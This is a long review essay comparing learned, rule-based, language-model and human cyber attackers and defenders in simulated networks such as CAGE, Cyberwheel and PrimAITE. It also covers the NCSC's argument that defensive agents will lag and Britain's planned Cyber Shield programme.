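Some learned defenders cope with new attackers, though this may not take much learning. The defender in *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) worked against several kinds of attacker, but so did a simple tripwire rule that ignored who was attacking. The learned policy also applied to only one network layout. In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues tested their runner-up entry from the CAGE contest on unseen networks and against an unfamiliar attack strategy, and its performance dropped in both cases.

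Lukáš and colleagues tested a smaller change. They made six versions of a simulated company network that differed only in the machines' numerical addresses. In each, the attacker had to find some data and send it to a server on the internet. The agents trained on five versions and then attacked the sixth. Companies routinely change these addresses, and doing so would barely slow down a human attacker who knew the network.

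| Red agent | How it prepared | Success on the sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | No training | 6.0% |
| Network trained on the full text of each observation | Trained until it won every episode on the five versions | 0% |
| Network trained on 12 summary features | 5,000 episodes | 2 to 3% |
| Network trained to adapt quickly | 100,000 episodes, then 150 practice episodes on the sixth version | 40.0% |
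| Agent that replaces addresses with descriptions | 331,000 episodes | 65.5% |
| Language model | No training in the gym | 95.1% |

The agent that had won every training episode won none on the sixth version and did worse than random actions. It converted each observation into a list of numbers, and observations that differed only in their addresses produced very different lists, so the new network looked unfamiliar to the agent even where nothing important had changed. The fifth agent in the table avoided this by storing "a host with this port open" instead of an address.

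Hiding the addresses isn't always enough. Agents that used the 12 summary features, which also contained no addresses, won only 2 or 3 percent of the time on the sixth version when they hadn't practised on it. Similar agents that trained and played on a single version won 25 to 35 percent of the time, so the agents were mediocre to begin with and lost most of what they had learned when the version changed. The agent trained to adapt quickly used the same 12 features and won 40 percent of the time after practising on the sixth version.

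### Attackers in three simulated networks

If gym results reflected general skill, the kind of attacker that does better in one gym should usually do better in the next. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two attacker designs. In both, a planner picked a tactic, an area of the network and a level of risk, and an executor chose the individual actions. One design used small neural networks trained with PPO for both parts, and the other used language models with no training for the task.

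The three settings were the fourth CAGE challenge (CAGE 4), which has several security zones, and two Cyberwheel networks with 100 and 1,010 hosts. Trained defenders with fixed policies protected all three. Shaikh and colleagues tried the PPO design with three rules for when to make a new plan, and the language-model design with three sets of models. They ran each of the 18 combinations of attacker and network for 200 episodes. An attacker succeeded if it disrupted at least one host.

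| Simulated network | PPO design, best of three | Foundation-Sec, a security model | gpt-oss, a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | 81.0% | 50.5% | 33.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts | 0.0% | 55.0% | 19.5% |

DeepHat, another language model specialised in security, disrupted nothing on any network. The PPO design's lead on the 100-host network also depended on the planning rule, since its worst version scored 51.0 percent, almost the same as Foundation-Sec. But the reversal on the largest network is too big for the planning rule to explain.

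Every attacker broke into at least one host in every episode, so the differences arose later in the attack. On the 1,010-host network, the PPO agents gained administrator rights in at most 3.5 percent of episodes, compared with 91 percent for the language model Foundation-Sec. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the PPO agents never learned this step on that network, while Foundation-Sec could already do it. In CAGE 4, the gpt-oss language-model agents gained administrator rights in every episode but did damage in only 2 percent.

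The PPO agents failed to learn on the large network itself, so this did not test transfer. We also can't say what caused the reversal, because the networks differed in more than size. The largest one allowed no movement out of the first subnet, and the rewards in Cyberwheel were different from those in CAGE 4. Still, the results show that a win in one gym is poor evidence of how an agent will do in another, and presumably worse evidence of how it will do on a company's network. They also give some reason to doubt that trained agents will improve as environments get bigger.

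Another check by Shaikh and colleagues shows that a good score can be misleading. They scrambled the planner's instructions to the PPO agent in CAGE 4, and the executor still took each action exactly as many times as before. The agent's success there did not depend on the strategic planning that its design seemed to provide.

### Policies that read the network as a graph

Gym researchers have a good reply to part of this. Many of the failures occur because older agents receive a network as a fixed list, in which the seventh entry, for example, always describes the same server. If the server moves to position nine, what the agent learned about it is still tied to position seven. King and colleagues instead give the agent a *graph*, in which each host is a node with some features and a line joins hosts that can communicate.

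The agent's neural network first updates the description of each host using its neighbours. In simplified form, the new description of host $i$ is

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(W\,\bar{h}_i + b\right)$$

where $\bar{h}_i$ is an average over the old descriptions of the host and its neighbours, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After two rounds, each description includes information from hosts up to two steps away. A final layer then turns each description into a score for every action the agent could take on that host.

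The same $W$ and $b$ apply to every host, so the order of the hosts makes no difference and their number can change. With ten possible actions per host, the agent computes 130 scores for a network of 13 hosts. If a host is added, it computes 140 scores without retraining. One version of the agent also computes a summary of the whole network and attaches it to each host's description, so the agent can take account of trouble in a distant part of the network.

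King and colleagues trained this version on one random 40-host network in Yawning Titan and tested it on 50 new ones. It scored 0.996, where 1 means the attacker took no hosts, while two older designs scored 0.17 and 0.20. It scored lower when trained and tested on smaller networks, with 0.82 for 10 hosts and 0.56 for 20. The agent trained on 40 hosts scored close to 1 on networks of up to 50 hosts, but its score declined on larger ones.

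King and colleagues also shuffled the order of the hosts in the second CAGE challenge. The graph agents' scores changed by less than 2 percent, while the score of an otherwise similar agent with a fixed list fell from −57 to −1,951, about as bad as acting at random. On the unshuffled network, the graph agent with the network summary had a penalty about 10 percent larger than the Cardiff agent's, which seems a small drawback. That agent also coped when a single host was added or removed, but had difficulty when eight users' machines were added at once.

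Other designs have produced similar results. Symes Thompson (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, trained an agent that treats each machine in the network as a separate item and processes the items with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. This agent could also defend networks of sizes it had not trained on. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes copies of one graph-based agent defending several parts of the CAGE 4 network that differ in size and layout.

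Agents that work across different networks usually lose some performance. The graph-based defenders in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) beat an untrained agent on new variants of a network but did worse than conventional agents trained on each variant. In *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), an agent moved to other layouts kept its typical performance, but its bad episodes got worse. Occasional severe failures are harder to accept than a slightly lower average, since one serious intrusion can outweigh months of good results.

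The claim that gym-trained agents only memorise one layout is out of date. King and colleagues' agent also did about as well or better against the slowed attackers, which is some evidence that agents can handle changes in their opponents. But those attackers were the familiar ones with pauses added, and all the tests took place in simulators. A graph policy still chooses from actions the designer provided and relies on the information available in the simulator. King and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to translate its simple actions into real security rules.

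### Whether language-model agents escape the objection

Language models seem much less sensitive to network layout. The one in Lukáš and colleagues' experiment won 250 of 263 episodes on a network it had never seen, and lost 12 of the other 13 because it used up its allowance of invalid actions. *COHORT* (2026) cites earlier work in which pretrained language models matched or beat purpose-trained agents in NetSecGame without training for each environment. In both cases the models chose from a list of actions supplied by the gym, so their success is evidence that they can adapt, but it leaves open whether they can handle real tools.

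They also faced no defender in Lukáš and colleagues' test. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) found that language models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters could not sustain a long attack on their own against the trained defenders of CAGE 4. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

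Most of the objection about menus no longer applies once a language-model agent has a command line on a real or emulated machine. The agent can write a command that no designer listed, adapt a technique that almost works, or look for a flaw that nobody has recorded. A defending agent can read the same logs as an analyst and has to work out for itself which machines are infected. Owners can still limit an agent to a menu by restricting its tools, as Banstola and colleagues did.

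However, practice with real tools can be unrealistic. Developers who train a language model on security puzzles usually give it targets known to contain a flaw, and an automatic check reports when the model has succeeded. A company's network may have no usable flaw, the valuable data may be somewhere unexpected, and an analyst may notice the tenth failed attempt. An agent could become excellent at puzzles and still be too noisy or too persistent for a real network. Sceptics of language-model agents therefore have to argue that the practice targets are too easy or too tidy, which is a weaker objection than saying that the agents have never used a real computer.

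## The view that attack will reach expert level before defence

Unrealistic practice is a problem for both attacking and defending agents, but Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that defenders also have difficulties that attackers don't. His September 2026 NCSC blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with the maxim, which he credits to security researcher Halvar Flake, that the problems of attack are all technical, while "all defensive problems are political problems".

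An attacker wants to know whether a working exploit exists for some flaw, or how to avoid detection, whereas defenders get stuck on office politics. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists examples from Chismon's post, such as finding the budget to replace an old server, agreeing on a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. These problems are political because they affect who pays, whose work has to stop, and who gets the blame if something goes wrong.

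The maxim is false if taken literally, because working out which of two hundred alerts is a real intrusion is a technical problem, and analysts spend much of their time on it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out a more careful argument from Chismon. An attacker's program gets a clear sign of success when an exploit works or when malware "calls home" to the attacker's server. Defence "doesn't always have a clear success state", because a quiet week may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is inside and unnoticed.

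Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. After a failed exploit, an attacker can usually try another. A defender acts on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between such an outage and one caused by an attack. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can.

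Some attackers have a lot to lose from failure. A noisy attempt can set off an alarm, which could undo months of a spy's work. A criminal who attacks thousands of companies has much less to lose from any one failure. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), MalwareTech recalls that the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to between 3 and 16 million computers. MalwareTech is criticising the current enthusiasm for fighting AI with AI, but the example also supports Chismon, because it shows that attackers were willing to let crude software act alone long before expert agents were available.

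### Isolating a laptop and isolating a payroll server

Chismon still wants defenders to automate what they safely can, starting with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports for analysts. He offers five tests for judging the risk of automating an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Suppose an agent flags a machine as possibly infected and could isolate it by cutting its network connection. If the five words are read in their ordinary senses, the tests give very different results for an employee's laptop and for the server that runs the payroll.

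| Test | Isolating a laptop | Isolating the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much does the action affect? | One machine and its user | All the staff, and every system that exchanges data with the server |
| Impact: how bad is the disruption? | One person loses an hour or two of work | People may get their pay late |
| Criticality: how much does the organisation depend on the machine? | Usually little | Heavily, above all just before payday |
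| Predictability: can anyone tell in advance what will happen? | Mostly, since laptops go offline all the time | Less so, because old links to other systems may fail in ways nobody wrote down |
| Reversibility: can staff undo it? | Yes, by reconnecting the laptop | Reconnecting is quick, but sorting out a missed payment run may take days |

The rule for restoring a host also works here. If isolating a machine costs $C$ and leaving an infected one connected costs $L$, the agent should isolate it when the probability of infection $p$ satisfies

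$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose $C$ is 1 and $L$ is 50 for the laptop, while $C$ is 300 and $L$ is 500 for the payroll server on the day before payday. The thresholds are then 2 percent for the laptop and 60 percent for the server. In the earlier example, one alert raised the probability of compromise to about 15 percent, which is enough to justify isolating the laptop but not the server. A second alert raised it to 77 percent, which is enough to justify isolating both.

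So a skilled agent could in principle handle the payroll server too, but it would need the value of $C$. On the day after payday, $C$ for isolating the server might be only 20, which would lower the threshold to 4 percent and make a single alert sufficient. The network's security logs don't contain the payroll calendar or show how angry the staff would be. A sensible owner might therefore let the agent isolate laptops on its own but require it to contact a person about the server.

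### A weaker signal to learn from

These arguments concern the use of agents. The prediction that attacking agents will become expert first also depends on a claim about training, that reinforcement learning gives agents less to learn from when no automatic check can distinguish success from failure.

On a live network the signal would be very weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that intruders try to get in on 2 percent of days. A good defensive policy stops 90 percent of the attempts and a mediocre one stops half. Intruders then succeed on 0.2 percent of days against the good policy and on 1 percent against the mediocre one. The chances of going 100 days without a successful intrusion are

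$$0.998^{100} \approx 0.82 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

A hundred quiet days are therefore only about 2.2 times as likely under the good policy, or about 1.5 times if the company notices only half of the successful intrusions. An attacker learns more from a single success when comparing a method that works half the time with one that works a tenth of the time, because a success is five times as likely with the better method.

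But both of the differences that Chismon describes are much smaller in training than on a live network. In a cyber gym, the designer chooses how often attacks occur, and the blue agent's reward can be as clear as the red agent's, as it was in Kunz and colleagues' experiment. Failure also does no lasting damage in a gym, because the network resets.

Training a defender still requires somebody to decide how heavily to penalise disruption. Stealing a file counts as success for an attacker on any network, but how many minutes without email a company would accept for a slightly lower risk of a break-in depends on the company. An agent trained with the wrong penalty will learn the wrong policy, even if the training works well. A defensive exercise also takes more work to build, since it needs a believable attacker and ordinary users whose work the defender can interrupt, while an attack exercise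 can start with a vulnerable machine and a hidden string.

That is a good reason to expect defence to lag in training, but not to assume the barrier is permanent. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the whole field is digital, so the feedback loop between training an AI and using it is short. This should help both sides. Lohn also collected nine arguments from the literature for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders, so a single asymmetry is unlikely to determine which side has the advantage.

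### What defenders have in their favour

Defenders control their own networks, so they can remove services they don't need, plant decoys and rehearse on a copy, while an intruder may be seeing the network for the first time. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate responses. It advises organisations to prepare now in ways that will "help retain a defender advantage", which implies that defenders already have one.

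Preparation can also change the answers to Chismon's five tests. If the company keeps a standby payroll server and has practised switching to it, isolating the main one is much less disruptive and much easier to undo. The company could then let an agent isolate the main server, even if the agent is no more skilled than before. But the company has to pay for the second server, and getting that budget approved is also a political problem.

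Some defensive work does have a clear success state. When an agent writes a patch for a flaw, a program can rerun the original attack to check that it now fails, then run the software's own tests to check that everything else still works. This is nearly as good a reward as a recovered string, though the tests may miss something. But it only covers writing the patch, and Chismon's examples are about the separate job of installing it on something like an old server that a hospital can't switch off.

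NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* adds that defenders can use the most capable models more easily, because attackers have to hide what they are doing. Both sides get better at finding flaws, but defenders report and fix the ones they find, which leaves fewer to attack. The NCSC has made a similar case. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* quotes it as saying that government teams have found vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. The same article notes that leading models can now carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks by themselves.

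Early experience is mixed. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that frontier AI could transform both attack and defence within months. By late September, according to Martin, software makers had issued patches at record rates and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. This counts somewhat against the view that attackers would benefit first, although a successful intrusion can stay hidden for a long time. The NCSC remains concerned, and in December it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

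### Cyber Shield

The NCSC and the government's science and technology department are developing Cyber Shield, a planned national system of red and blue agents, although Chismon says nobody can yet rely on such a system. The red agents would look for weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and the blue agents would defend them in real time. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* explains that the agents might one day work together as human red and blue teams do, within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators.

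The plan, published in July 2026, lists six functions. The agents must be reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes to live systems, and they must cooperate securely while separate organisations control them. They should find and fix flaws automatically and share what they learn. The system would also scan important British internet addresses for weaknesses and take rapid national measures, such as blocking malicious domains. The last function gets a mixed result on Chismon's tests, because staff can unblock a domain in minutes but a mistake would affect the whole country.

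Some of the scanning already exists, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC acknowledges that parts of the plan need significant research progress. The plan's agents would first identify threats and then move towards automatic repair, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. This order fits Chismon's advice, because a wrong repair can stop a service, which is worse than wasting an analyst's time with a wrong report.

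Critics mostly welcomed the aim but doubted that organisations could use the result. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old systems and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a cyber training company, asked whether anyone would act on all the findings from a large scanner. A critic quoted by IT Brief UK said that the NCSC's post "contains its own rebuttal", because the NCSC blames many successful attacks on late updates and outdated systems, then proposes autonomous repair for networks that can't manage a basic patch cycle.

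Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, objected that many break-ins come from weak passwords, poor monitoring and misconfigured systems, and that an AI agent wouldn't flag much of this. He seems too pessimistic about agents, since ordinary scanners already check for weak passwords and bad configurations. Martin reports that when models from four leading AI companies got into real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, most did so by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A red agent can find such weaknesses, but people may still have to be persuaded to fix them.

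In May, Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reported a plan to have the system running within five years. The July plan was to "test, iterate, scale", but it gave no dates. In November, *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (Galbraith, 2026) put the combined budget for Cyber Shield and a second programme, NERV, at £130 million. In the agency's 2026 annual review, *Cyber Shield* (NCSC, 2026) still describes a programme "to build" agentic detection, analysis and response. Cyber Shield is therefore evidence that the government expects blue agents to become useful, but it does not yet show how good they are.

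### Skill and permission to act

The prediction that defence will lag combines two claims: that blue agents will choose their actions less well than red agents do, relative to human experts, and that organisations will be slower to let blue agents act. Researchers can test the first claim by giving agents and human analysts the same intrusion on the same emulated network, then measuring what the attacker achieved and how long services were down. The second depends on how often the agent's actions harm live systems, how bad the worst mistakes are, and whether someone is willing to take responsibility for them.

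An agent could outperform every analyst in the emulated network and still have no authority over the payroll server. A brilliant human analyst would also lack that authority on the first day of a new job. But a simple rule can be allowed to quarantine suspicious email attachments without expert-level skill, because its mistakes are small and easy to undo.

Policy researchers already treat permission to act as a separate problem. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a one-page summary of Lohn and colleagues' report, recommends better training gyms and, separately, thresholds for authorising defensive agents. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (2026) proposes explicit thresholds at which a person must step in. In international guidance summarised in New Business, the NCSC and its co-authors tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The guidance covers all agents, so a company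 that follows it would restrict even an expert defensive agent.

Most of Chismon's argument supports the claim about permission. The risk of outages and the need for an accountable person are reasons to restrict what an agent may do, however skilled it is. Only the lack of a signal of success directly affects skill, and a good training environment can supply much of that signal.

Still, an agent without permission to act may have trouble becoming or staying expert. If an attack takes five minutes and approval takes twenty, even perfect advice arrives too late. An agent that can only recommend actions also learns whether the analyst agreed, but seldom what would have happened if the analyst had chosen differently. Training on that record would teach it to imitate analysts, and in Silver and colleagues' Go experiments, a player trained to imitate humans was weaker than one trained by reinforcement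 learning.

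## Blue agents in simulated networks, compared with rules and with people

In a cyber gym, a blue agent can restore any server without permission, and a mistake only lowers its score. Gyms are therefore a good place to measure an agent's skill separately from how far its owner trusts it. They test whether an agent can match an expert in the most modest sense, where both choose from the same set of actions. Blue agents trained in gyms now defend very well against scripted attackers. It is much less clear whether they do so better than a good set of rules or a professional defender, because few researchers have compared them.

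### Two contests on a 13-computer network

Most of the evidence comes from the CAGE Challenges, public contests run by a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Entrants submit a blue agent, and the organisers run it against their own red agents.

The first two contests each used a network of 13 hosts in three parts. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second contest's network, with ordinary users' machines in one part, company servers in another, and a server that keeps a factory running in the third. Red starts with full control of one user's machine and tries to reach the factory's server and disrupt it. One scripted attacker knows the network and takes the shortest route, while another has to explore and tries to take over every host in one part before moving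 to the next. A third red agent does nothing, which tests whether blue leaves a healthy network alone. Wolk and colleagues note that simulated users also set off false alarms.

At each step, blue can monitor the whole network, analyse one host, set up a decoy service on a host, remove red from a host, or restore the host from a clean copy. Removal fails once red has full control of the host, but restoring always works. *Ask the Expert* (2026) counts 54 possible actions in CAGE 1 and 145 in CAGE 2, which offered several kinds of decoy. (Lohn and colleagues' count of 158 for CAGE 2 is higher by exactly one action per host.)

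Blue's reward at each step of CAGE 2 is

$$r_t = -0.1\,(h_t - 1) - v_t - b_t - 10\,d_t$$

where $h_t$ is the number of ordinary hosts that red fully controls, $v_t$ is the number of servers it fully controls, $b_t$ is 1 if blue restores a host, and $d_t$ is 1 if red disrupts the factory's server. The formula subtracts 1 from $h_t$ because blue can't remove red from its starting host. A perfect score is zero. Restoring a user's machine costs as much as leaving red in control of it for ten steps, so it is worth doing mainly to stop red from moving on. A single disruption of the factory's server costs as much as ten restorations.

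The organisers ran each entry 1,000 times against each red agent, in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps. According to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the winner of CAGE 1 lost an average of 8.09 points in 100 steps against the direct attacker and 4.58 against the wandering one. The paper concludes that, on average, red never compromised the factory's server. But red could still have disrupted it occasionally, since one disruption in every five episodes would add only 2 points to the average loss.

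CAGE 2 drew 18 entries. Kiely and colleagues report a confidence interval for each trial, and the table uses the midpoints of these intervals. The totals cover both attackers and all three episode lengths.

| CAGE 2 entry | Direct attacker, 100 steps | Wandering attacker, 100 steps | Total of six trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, with some hand-written rules | −13.8 | −16.6 | −54.6 |
| Many policies that vote on each action | −11.4 | −19.4 | −56.9 |
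| Hierarchical, without hand-written rules | −12.8 | −17.7 | −57.1 |
| Best entry with a single policy | −19.6 | −18.7 | −70.1 |
| Weakest hierarchical entry | −17.4 | −57.7 | −119.7 |
| Lowest-scoring entry in the full evaluation | −24.0 | −67.9 | −145.7 |

Kiely and colleagues conclude that hierarchical agents, in which one policy chooses between others, generally did best, but the weakest hierarchical entry lost more than twice as many points as the strongest. Very different strategies earned similar scores. The top entry mostly analysed hosts and removed red before it gained full control, while the next two relied on decoys. A decoy takes blue one step to set up and usually wastes at least two of red's steps.

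Only one entry to CAGE 2 used no neural network. It used tree search, which tries out many possible continuations before each action, and it scored lowest. That score is weak evidence, because the entry was so slow that the organisers could run only two episodes of each trial. The winner combined learning with rules, and nobody entered a purely hand-written defender, so we can't use CAGE 2 to measure how far learning beats rules.

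### How one policy chooses another

The Cardiff agent, which won CAGE 2, had a specialist policy for each attacker. This is efficient when the defender knows all possible attackers in advance, but the agent can make serious errors in choosing a policy, as it did when King and colleagues slowed the attackers down.

Later hierarchical agents divide the work by task, which suits the larger networks of recent contests. CAGE 3 had several agents defend a network of drones together. CAGE 4 returned to an organisation's computers, with five blue agents that each guard a different part of the network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how red starts in an outside contractor's network and how simulated staff occasionally let it into another host by falling for a phishing message. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases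 that change which parts of the network may communicate. Each blue agent sees only its own part and can send the others eight bits per step. The blue team loses points when staff can't do their work or when red disrupts a system.

H-MARL is a hierarchical design for this contest. Shaikh and colleagues describe its separate sub-policies for investigating the network and recovering hosts, and Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined its code. Each of the five agents works roughly like this:

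1. CAGE 4 shows an alert only at the step when it occurs, so the software around the agent stores it. The host stays flagged until the agent removes red from it or restores it.
2. If the agent's last action is still running, it waits. Analysing a host or setting up a decoy takes two steps, removing red takes three, and restoring takes five.
3. Once the agent is free, its top-level policy chooses a sub-policy, such as investigation or recovery.
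4. The sub-policy chooses an action and a host. The recovery sub-policy, for example, may decide to restore a particular server.

This division gives each sub-policy fewer actions to learn, and it also seems to make recovery more accurate. By the measure H-MARL's designers used, about three quarters of its recovery actions targeted hosts that red had infected. On a similar measure, the figure was about a third for KEEP, a graph-based defender without this hierarchy.

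H-MARL has two versions. One learns the top-level choice between sub-policies, while H-MARL Expert leaves that choice to a policy designed by experts and learns only the sub-policies. The learned version scored −181.62 and the expert version −129.53, so using human knowledge for the top-level choice seems to have helped. HC-MARL, a later hierarchical design, instead uses human knowledge to restrict which actions its agents may take, based on signs of compromise. Rice and colleagues note that this restriction adds 242 points and accounts for all of HC-MARL's lead over competing methods.

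### What the CAGE 4 scores are worth

The CAGE 4 winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46. KEEP came fifth of 14 with −193.68, and H-MARL Expert, released after the contest, would have come third. These are strong results, because a blue team that does nothing scores about −6,593, and KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid 97 to 98 percent of that loss. Rice and colleagues reran both and got scores close to the published ones, but found several reasons to give little weight to small differences in score.

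One reason is chance. KEEP picks its actions partly at random, and its average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the leading entries vary as much, the 4.65-point gap between the winner and the runner-up could easily be luck. Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired some defects in KEEP's training program and trained it from scratch three times, and the three agents scored −317, −219 and −190. The 52-point gap between the two versions of H-MARL could therefore also be partly due to a lucky training run.

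The scoring is another problem. CAGE 4 deducts a point each time a blue agent requests a host restore, although the contest's published reward tables don't mention this. KEEP makes about 77 such requests per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37, which accounts for 40 of the 51 points between them in Rice and colleagues' tests. The simulator also silently discards any order to an agent that is still busy, but still deducts the point if the order was a restore request. KEEP and H-MARL both check whether they are busy. When Rice and colleagues turned this check off in H-MARL, its loss more than doubled, from 136 to 282, even though it carried out the same actions.

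Both agents also did far worse against a more damaging attacker. Rice and colleagues gave this attacker the same list of actions as the standard one, but made it quicker to seize full control and more likely to do damage and to return to hosts it already held. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. A high ranking in the contest mostly shows that an agent has learned to handle the contest's own attacker.

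### Rules written by people

Rice and colleagues also wrote simple rules that used an exact list of the hosts red had infected, which no real defender has. In one test, whenever an idle agent had an infected host in its part of the network, a rule restored that host, and KEEP made all other decisions. Against the standard attacker, adding the rule changed the score by −5.5 points (95 percent confidence interval −21.3 to 10.1). KEEP, working only from alerts, therefore did about as well on its own as it did with the rule.

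Against the more damaging attacker, the rules did much better than the learned agents. Rice and colleagues' figures imply that a hand-written defender with perfect information scored about −275, compared with −1,116 for KEEP and −843 for H-MARL Expert. The comparison is unfair to the learned agents, because part of the gap comes from what they couldn't see. But it does show that a defender that knew where the attacker was could have prevented most of the damage.

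A fairer comparison comes from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, a large research programme funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. By August 2024 the programme had carried out twenty projects in its more mature area of work, and its researchers reported that their agents outperformed rule-based defenders developed by human experts.

In PrimAITE, the programme's own cyber gym, researchers trained a PPO agent to defend a network against a simple attack that tries to knock out a service. They compared it with rules developed with an expert who had more than ten years' experience. The agent beat random actions in every case but earned a higher average reward than the rules in only about half, which suggests that the agent and the rules were roughly level.

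The agent's clearer advantage was that it could adapt. When the researchers expanded the list of defensive actions, it soon performed almost perfectly with the new list, whereas rewriting the rules would have taken a prohibitive amount of work even for this simple problem. The agent also coped with an accidental mistake in the network's configuration that the rules missed. An organisation whose network changes every month might therefore prefer the agent even if it defended no better than newly written rules, provided that retraining takes less work than rewriting.

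Other projects in the programme had weaker baselines or none. Agents that protected a convoy of partly self-driving military vehicles beat agents that acted at random. In a simulation of a ship's propulsion and cooling systems, teams of agents found winning strategies more than 95 percent of the time even when they received only three quarters of the alerts. The largest network that any of the trained defenders had protected successfully had about twenty machines.

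One project tested its agent against a real attack on a physical test network of servers, laptops, sensors and a small robot. The researchers judged the agent's actions comparable to a human defender's. In one case, it blocked the connection the intruder was using and left the rest of the machine's traffic alone. This is encouraging, but the judgement covered only three stages of an attack, and no human defended the same network for comparison.

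### People who played the same kind of game

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a web page where people can defend a CybORG network. In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023), 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, used it to protect seven hosts. Only 12 of them had more than five years' experience in network operations and security and at least a master's degree in a related field. Participants earned $4.50 each, plus a bonus based on their score.

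The page listed each host with its latest detected activity and how badly it seemed to be compromised. The players could monitor the network, or analyse, clean or restore one host. After two short practice games, each person played seven games of 25 steps against either the direct attacker or the wandering one. They lost an average of 56 points per game to the direct attacker and 35 to the wandering one. Doing nothing would have lost them 160 and 100 points respectively, so they avoided about 65 percent of that loss in both cases. Players who faced the direct attacker improved with practice, because they learned to anticipate its next move.

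These losses aren't directly comparable with the CAGE 1 winner's average loss of 2.83 points in 30 steps against the direct attacker, because the networks and the available actions were different. The agent had also trained for the contest, while the players had spent less than an hour on the whole study, including the instructions. Still, the gap is so wide that the trained agent would probably beat most of these players on equal terms. The main limitation is that the players weren't experts, so even a fair win against them would be weak evidence of how the agent would do against professionals.

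The same group compared people with a program in *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024), but the program was a model of human memory rather than a reinforcement learning agent. It stores past situations, its actions and their outcomes, then favours the action with the best remembered outcomes. Like the people, the program did worse against the direct attacker at first but improved more against that attacker. The people learned more efficiently, playing seven games each while the program played 2,000.

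In a more recent experiment that did include reinforcement learning, *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) recruited 83 Mechanical Turk workers who said they worked in software and IT services, and analysed the 80 who finished the game. The game was much simpler than CybORG. In each of 40 rounds, the defender chose one of six machines to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. The attacker was a learning agent that acted mostly at random at first, then increasingly used what it had learned. Half the people saw forecasts of where the attacker might strike next. Two kinds of automated defender played the same game, learning as they went.

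People protected slightly more of the data than the automated defenders in the first ten rounds and in the last twenty, while the automated defenders did better in rounds 11 to 20. The differences were small, and Aref and colleagues treat them as descriptive. The measure also leaves little room for skill to show. If both sides picked machines at random, the defender would on average protect

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.86$$

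of the data, because an attack succeeds only when the defender has chosen a different machine. The people averaged 0.859 with the forecasts and 0.853 without. Against an attacker that gets better, such scores may still take some skill, but they can't separate good defenders from mediocre ones. The automated defenders also had only 40 rounds of experience, so the result tells us more about how quickly people learn than about how well a fully trained agent plays.

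Professionals are hard to recruit because, as Prebot and colleagues explain, people with the right skills are scarce and often too busy to take part. Aref and colleagues name professional defenders as a next step and estimate that detecting a small difference would take about 175 people in each group. Cyber exercises offer another way to reach skilled operators. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* describes a 2022 experiment in which Blakely, Billings and colleagues gave a prototype defensive agent to three of six teams, chosen at random. They tested whether the agent helped its human team, not whether it could match a person. With only three teams in each group, the experiment also had little chance of detecting anything but a large effect.

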